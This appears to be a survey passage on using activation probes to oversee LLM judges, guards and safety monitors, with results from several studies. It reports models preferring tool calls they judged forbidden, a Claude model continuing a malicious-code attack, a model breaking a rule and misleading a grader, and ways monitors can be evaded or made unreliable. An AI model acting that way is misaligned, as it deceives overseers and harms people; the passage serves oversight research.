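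In 60 test scenarios, the proposed call would have worked but broke a policy. Qwen3-32B correctly judged the call as one to block and still preferred it in 16 of them, Mistral Small 3.2 in 35 and Gemma 3 27B in all 60. (Every call in this set deserved "BLOCK", so these counts don't show whether the models can also recognise permitted calls.)

Chen and colleagues tested whether the models still represented the policy when choosing an action. They trained a probe on activations from the judging prompt and applied it unchanged to activations from the action prompt. They removed the words "ALLOW" and "BLOCK" from the scenarios, worded the two prompts differently and tested on types of policy that weren't in the probe's training data. The best AUROCs were 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best layer after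 seeing the results and had only 30 test scenarios. Still, while a model is choosing an action, its activations seem to contain information about whether the call is allowed.

That information had little influence on the choice. Steering along a direction that reliably pushed the judgment towards "BLOCK" moved the choice only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as equally strong steering along a direction derived from the choice itself. The result was similar when the choice followed the judgment in the same text. With the word "BLOCK" held fixed in that text, changing the activations before it had no clearly larger effect on the choice than a random change did.

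Changing the written verdict in the action prompt from "Safety judgment: ALLOW" to "Safety judgment: BLOCK" moved all three models strongly away from the forbidden call. For Qwen, the shift was 0.132 on the researchers' preference scale, compared with about 0.095 from steering along the choice direction. The models therefore responded much more to a verdict in the text than to the internal state that would have produced it. Chen and colleagues report the size of these shifts but not how many choices they reversed.

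The UK AI Security Institute found a parallel in simulated replays of an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. The model often continued the attack even when, asked separately, it answered that this would harm real people (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

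## Reading judges' activations in automated oversight

Gulati and Wunder used a probe to choose which answers a person should check. A safety team with access to a judge's activations can do the same for the judge's verdicts, and the probe only has to give wrong verdicts worse scores than right ones. The team can also replace the verdict with the probe's result, but then the probe has to be right more often than the judge. A third option is to run a probe that takes little compute over all traffic and call a full judge only on what the probe flags. This requires a very low false-alarm rate because nearly all the traffic is harmless.

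### Estimating whether a verdict is right

A judge that is unsure could abstain and pass the item to a person, but judges tend to state more confidence than their accuracy supports. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes to supply a better estimate. Their judges compared two replies, reasoned in writing, described their uncertainty and then gave a verdict. A linear probe read the residual stream at the last token, usually in a middle layer, and learned to predict whether the verdict was right. Training minimised the Brier score,

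Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where p_i is the probe's estimate that verdict i is right, and y_i is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. An estimate of 0.9 costs 0.01 when the verdict is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so the loss punishes overconfidence heavily.

The researchers trained the probes on about 23,000 pairs of replies, some with human preferences and some with checkable answers, and tested them on two benchmarks not used in training. To measure calibration error, they sorted verdicts into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. If a judge outputs 90% confidence for 100 verdicts and 70 are right, the gap in that bin is 0.20. The last two columns of the table give the AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The J1 judges are models fine-tuned for judging.

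| Judge | Calibration error, JudgeBench: stated | Probe | Calibration error, RewardBench: stated | Probe | AUROC, JudgeBench: stated | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.145 | 0.468 | 0.524 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.106 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.263 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.190 | 0.535 | 0.554 |
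| J1 Llama 70B | 0.155 | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.620 | 0.632 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.128 | 0.689 | 0.691 |

On the harder benchmark, JudgeBench, the probes roughly halved the calibration error. They also did better than sampling ten verdicts and using the share that agreed, which takes about ten times as much computation. On the easier RewardBench, the judges' stated confidence was better calibrated than the probes in all six cases. The judges were right more often there, so their high confidence was closer to their actual accuracy, while the probes' estimates stayed low. Radharapu and colleagues regard this caution as an advantage where false positives are especially harmful, but low confidence in sound verdicts also sends people items they didn't need to review.

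The AUROC columns matter more than calibration error for choosing which verdicts to review. If a judge is right on 70 of 100 verdicts, a probe that outputs 0.70 every time has no calibration error, but a reviewer can't use it to find the 30 wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the probes mainly brought average confidence closer to the judges' actual accuracy. They ranked verdicts only slightly better than stated confidence did, and with the Llama models neither did much better than guessing.

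Labels may account for much of the probes' advantage over the judge's stated confidence. The probes learned from thousands of verdicts marked right or wrong, whereas the stated confidence was left unadjusted. An overseer with the same labels could correct the stated confidence without reading activations, by replacing every stated 90% with the judge's measured accuracy at that level.

### Predicting a flip from one run

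Running a judge again with the two replies swapped exposes position bias but doubles the compute. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested whether the activations from one run can predict which verdicts would flip if the replies were swapped.

Four small judges reasoned briefly about 534 pairs of replies from JudgeBench, stated their confidence and chose one reply from each pair. The probe read the residual stream just before the verdict. Its baseline was a classifier that combined the stated confidence, the logits of the two verdict words, the difference in length between the replies and the judge's choice. For the last column, the researchers trained a probe on JudgeBench and applied it unchanged to 1,802 pairs from MT-Bench.

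| Judge | Verdicts that flipped | AUROC, combined baseline | AUROC, probe | AUROC, probe on MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3 4B | 31% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The baseline should include the judge's choice because a judge that favours the first reply will mostly flip its verdict, when the replies are swapped, on pairs where it chose the first. When Shaik and colleagues compared only pairs where the judge had made the same choice, the probe's lead grew to between 0.108 and 0.126. Random variation doesn't explain the flips, since repeating the same order on 100 pairs changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47.

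This is some of the better evidence for reading a judge's activations, because the baseline includes the output logits, the probe transferred to another benchmark, and the training labels came from running the judge twice, with no human annotation. The baseline may still have missed something a reader could detect in the text, such as how similar the two replies are in quality.

The possible saving is modest. Qwen3 8B flipped on 37% of the pairs, and even with a perfect predictor those pairs would need a second run. That averages 1.37 runs per pair instead of two, a saving of 31%. A real predictor would save less or miss some flips, and Shaik and colleagues didn't measure the saving at any threshold.

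A verdict that doesn't flip can also be wrong. The four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the stable pairs and on 47% to 51% of the pairs that flipped. A predicted flip is therefore a good reason to distrust a verdict, but a prediction of no flip gives limited reassurance.

### A guard built from internal layers

A probe that replaces the verdict has to produce the right label itself. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built a guard of this kind, called SIREN, from a frozen general-purpose model and a small added classifier. SIREN averages each layer's activations over all the tokens of a text. A linear probe for each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, identifies the numbers that best predict harm. SIREN keeps those numbers and multiplies them by a weight for their layer,

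a_ℓ = (F_ℓ − F_min) / (F_max − F_min)

where F_ℓ is the F1 score of that layer's probe on validation data, and F_min and F_max are the lowest and highest such scores. The worst layer thus gets a weight of zero. A small neural network combines the numbers from all the layers into one decision. On a model with four billion parameters, this adds 14 million trainable ones.

SIREN on Qwen3-4B had an average F1 score of 86.7 across seven benchmarks, compared with 83.4 for Qwen3Guard, which the Qwen team fine-tuned from the same model. On Llama 3.1 8B, SIREN scored 86.3, compared with 77.0 for Llama Guard 3.

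SIREN's lead over Qwen3Guard depends heavily on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where SIREN scored 91.2 and Qwen3Guard scored 78.3. Without that benchmark, their averages are 85.9 and 84.3. Qwen3Guard's F1 score on the same benchmark also changed by more than 12 points between its strict and loose modes, so its threshold probably explains part of the difference.

SIREN also learned from the training portions of the same seven benchmarks, so it learned what each set of annotators counted as harmful. Jiao and colleagues found that its precision and recall were more evenly balanced across benchmarks than the guards', and suggest that general-purpose models already contain a consistent idea of harm. But training on each benchmark's labels would produce the same balance. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning a guard on those labels.

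A benchmark of harmful reasoning traces is a better test because SIREN was not trained on it. SIREN also beat the guards on this benchmark, by an average of 11.2 F1 points with the Llama 8B models. It could also classify text while a model was still writing it, by averaging the activations up to the latest token. In this setting, it caught more harmful examples than a version of Qwen3Guard built for the same purpose.

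These are good results for a practical detector, but they provide little evidence about whether guards' activations contain information missing from their verdicts. SIREN used activations from the general-purpose models, not from the guards it outperformed. A linear probe on the best single layer of Qwen3-4B had an F1 score of about 79, below Qwen3Guard's. SIREN outperformed the guard only when a neural network combined many layers, and a classifier that flexible may do some of the judging itself.

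Jiao and colleagues estimate that SIREN needs about a quarter of the computation a guard model does, because SIREN only reads the text once, while a guard must also generate several tokens. The saving would be much smaller compared with a guard like the original Llama Guard, whose first output token determines the verdict.

Before replacing a judge with any such probe, or training other models on the probe's labels, an overseer can check how well a classifier given only each text's length predicts the labels.

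### Screening a million exchanges

Screening is harder than benchmark scores suggest, because harmful exchanges are rare in ordinary use. Suppose that 1,000 of a million exchanges are harmful. A probe with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 800 of them, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless exchanges. Only 7.4% of the flagged exchanges would be harmful, so a product that blocked every flagged exchange would mostly block harmless ones.

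A full judge can read the 10,790 flagged exchanges instead. With 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate on them, it would confirm 720 harmful exchanges and wrongly flag about 200 harmless ones, so 78% of its flags would be correct. Used alone on all the traffic, the same judge would catch 900 harmful exchanges but raise 19,980 false alarms. The two stages together would miss 280 harmful exchanges, 200 of them because the first stage did not flag them.

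If c₁ is the cost of the probe and c₂ the cost of the judge per exchange, and f is the share of exchanges the probe passes on, the average cost is

cost = c₁ + f·c₂

With a probe that costs 0.1% as much as the judge, this comes to about 1.2% of the cost of judging everything.

The example assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. In practice, the judge may also wrongly flag the harmless exchanges that the probe flags, which would raise the judge's false-alarm rate above 2%. Guards and probes also tend to miss the same indirectly worded requests, so a second stage won't reliably catch what the first misses.

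The example also assumes that the probe's false-alarm rate stays at 1%. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, found that such rates can change between datasets. A probe with a threshold set to flag 1% of safe replies in one dataset flagged 3.9% in the test set. With a threshold set for 5%, it flagged 19%. At a rate of 3.9%, the probe in the example would send 38,961 harmless exchanges to the judge, almost four times as many as planned.

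### Cheap monitors at Anthropic

Screening takes the least extra computation when the probe reads the protected model's activations, which the model computes anyway to answer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested this approach at Anthropic on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They trained several detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They then tested the detectors on prompts disguised in unfamiliar ways and on prompts that people had written to attack other classifiers.

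The main measure was the area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate, using only the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice (0.1% to 10%, spaced logarithmically).

A linear probe that reported the highest moving average of its scores did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the protected model. A detector made by retraining only the protected model's final layer did about as well as a classifier that used 25% as much. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier.

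Cunningham and colleagues then used the lightweight detectors to select which prompts to send to a full-sized classifier. This cut the compute needed for detection by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing performance. Some two-stage systems did slightly better than the full-sized classifier alone, because the first stage filtered out more of the prompts the classifier would have wrongly flagged than of those it would have correctly flagged.

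The cost figures are only illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the models' architecture confidential. A more serious gap is that nobody attacked these detectors directly. If an attacker learns to evade the weak first stage, the strong second stage never checks the attack.

### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Averaging activations over a prompt fails when the harmful part is short. An attack of 200 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt contributes about 0.02% of the average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* how Google ran into this problem while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in its products.

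Reporting the highest score of any token avoids the dilution, but a longer harmless prompt has more chances to contain one high-scoring token. The researchers compromised by averaging the scores in every window of ten tokens and reporting the highest average. An attention mechanism, trained with the rest of the probe, sets each token's weight within a window.

The table compares this probe with simpler probes and with Gemini models prompted to detect attacks. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probes were trained only on short prompts, except where noted in the table.

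| Detector | Overall error | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, rewritten as stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 9% | 6% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11% | 55% | 42% |
| Linear probe, average | 6.2% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% | 48% |
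| Linear probe, highest moving average | 8.6% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11% | 2% | 14% |
| Attention probe | 3.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10% | 88% | 43% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 2.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9% | 1% | 36% |
| Ten-token windows | 2.6% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% | 42% |

Most of the probes performed similarly on short prompts. On long ones, the averaging probe missed nearly every attack, and the moving-average probe raised false alarms on 13.6% of harmless prompts. Testing only on short prompts would not have revealed either failure. Training on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

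In the paper's results table, one variant of the window probe has an error of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. This contradicts the claim in the paper's text that the variant outperforms every prompted model. The reason to use the probe is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted model.

Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with Gemini by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. They used the probe's verdict when the score was very low or very high, and Gemini's when it fell in between. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide and overlap, so this is better evidence that the combination saves money than that it improves accuracy. Attacks rewritten as stories remained a problem for every method they tested.

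These probes and Anthropic's read the protected model's activations rather than a judge's, so their success isn't evidence either way about whether a judge's activations contain information missing from its verdict.

### A probe or a better question

Someone who already runs a judge can try simpler changes before training a probe on it. They can ask a plainer question, change the threshold, have the judge reason before its verdict, or average the results from two answer orders. Any of these may be enough, and none requires access to activations.

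Prompted probing combines the two approaches. Tillman and Mossing asked GPT-4o about harm before reading its activations, which let them use fewer labels. Placing the question after the passage worked almost as well as mentioning the category both before and after it, and takes less computation. To check a 1,000-token passage for five kinds of harm with 40-token questions, the model can process the passage once and then each question, for a total of 1,200 tokens. If the category comes first, the model has to process the passage five times, for a total of more than 5,200 tokens.

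Prompted probes also generalized well to new material. Probes trained only on English passages worked relatively well on other languages, while probes on sparse autoencoder features transferred poorly. Adding up to 32 labelled examples to the prompt, so that the model's own answers could also benefit from labels, didn't improve those answers and made them worse on harassment and violence.

However, Tillman and Mossing put little effort into the wording of their questions and didn't let the model reason before it answered. They acknowledge that this probably understates what prompting can do. Their largest gap between probes and answers was in detecting GPT-4o's own factual errors, and recalling a fact may depend more on reasoning than detecting violence does.

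The matched comparison by Guan and colleagues favours reading the text when accuracy is the priority. On replies by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.996 for Qwen3Guard and 0.995 for a seven-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned on labels from the same dataset as the probe's. Qwen3Guard needed roughly 760,000 times as much additional computation as a probe that averages over short stretches of text. That probe had the fewest false alarms when the monitors checked replies as the model wrote them. It caught 91% of harmful replies and flagged 1.7% of safe ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 95% and flagged 5.8%.

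For most classification, a well-prompted or fine-tuned language model is the sensible default, and there should be a specific reason to use a probe instead. The clearest reason is that a probe needs little extra compute if the model has already produced the activations. A probe can also help when people can label examples of what they want but can't describe it in an instruction, or when a judge ranks items well but gives unreliable confidence figures.

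Another reason to read a judge's activations is that its answer may not be trustworthy. Tillman and Mossing point out that training might give a model an incentive to pass unsafe outputs, especially when the monitor and the monitored model share weights. The monitoring question could then prompt the model to cover up. A probe on the activations from the original task has an advantage in that case, because it works without a monitoring question. This is a reason to keep such probes available, though Tillman and Mossing didn't test a model that behaved this way.

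### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can detect only what its labels define. An activation verbalizer is a language model that turns an activation vector into a written description, so an overseer could look for a problem without knowing in advance what to label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained verbalizers for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

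The verbalizer V receives one activation vector h and writes a description. A second model, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average error

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so the verbalizer earns a reward for descriptions that preserve what was in the vector. This needs no labels about harm or truth. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

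In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. The verbalizer described reasoning about misleading a grader, which appeared nowhere in the model's written output. An overseer could apply the same method to a judge just before it answers "safe" and check the verbalizer's description for any mention of harm.

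The descriptions also contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, a verbalizer named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the input, and this rate stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

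Themes in a judge's activations help less with safety verdicts. A judge will presumably represent weapons when it reads a refusal to discuss them, as it would with a harmful reply about weapons, but the overseer needs to know whether the judge took the reply to be harmful.

A verbalizer may also make the judgment itself instead of reading it from the judge's activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tests activation oracles, a related kind of model that answers questions about another model's activations. The public oracles for Qwen3 often recovered and paraphrased the words near an activation, or answered from their own knowledge. They scored at or near chance on three tasks where nearby text couldn't help. Asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the other model had written it, they gave the same few numbers whatever the problem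 was.

An oracle reading a safety judge's activations could recover a harmful phrase, recognise the harm itself and report it, even if the judge hadn't recognised it. The overseer would then be getting the oracle's opinion instead of the judge's. A researcher could identify answers that come from the oracle's own knowledge by asking it the same question without the activations. To detect when the oracle is only paraphrasing text it recovered, the researcher would also need tasks whose answers can't be inferred from the nearby words.

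### Access, labels and upkeep

All these methods need activations, so customers of closed models have to probe an open-weight judge instead. A developer could provide a probe's scores without releasing the weights, but outsiders would then have to trust the developer's tests of the probe.

Most of the probes also need labels, though flip prediction generates its own. A company that changes its safety policy can edit a prompted judge's instructions in minutes, but it has to relabel examples before retraining a probe.

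An update to the model can have the same effect. Radharapu and colleagues note that fine-tuning a judge may change what its activations store, so the probe may need retraining. The probe's threshold also needs checking, since the false-alarm rate can change even when the probe still ranks items correctly. Training a model against the probe that monitors it can also make the probe unreliable.

When harm is rare, it is hard to tell that a probe has stopped working. In the example of a million exchanges, the probe misses 200 harmful ones among the 989,210 it doesn't flag. A reviewer who read 5,000 unflagged exchanges at random would expect to find one harmful one. Regular tests with known harmful examples would detect a decline sooner, as long as the examples include the long, disguised and indirectly worded material on which probes have failed.
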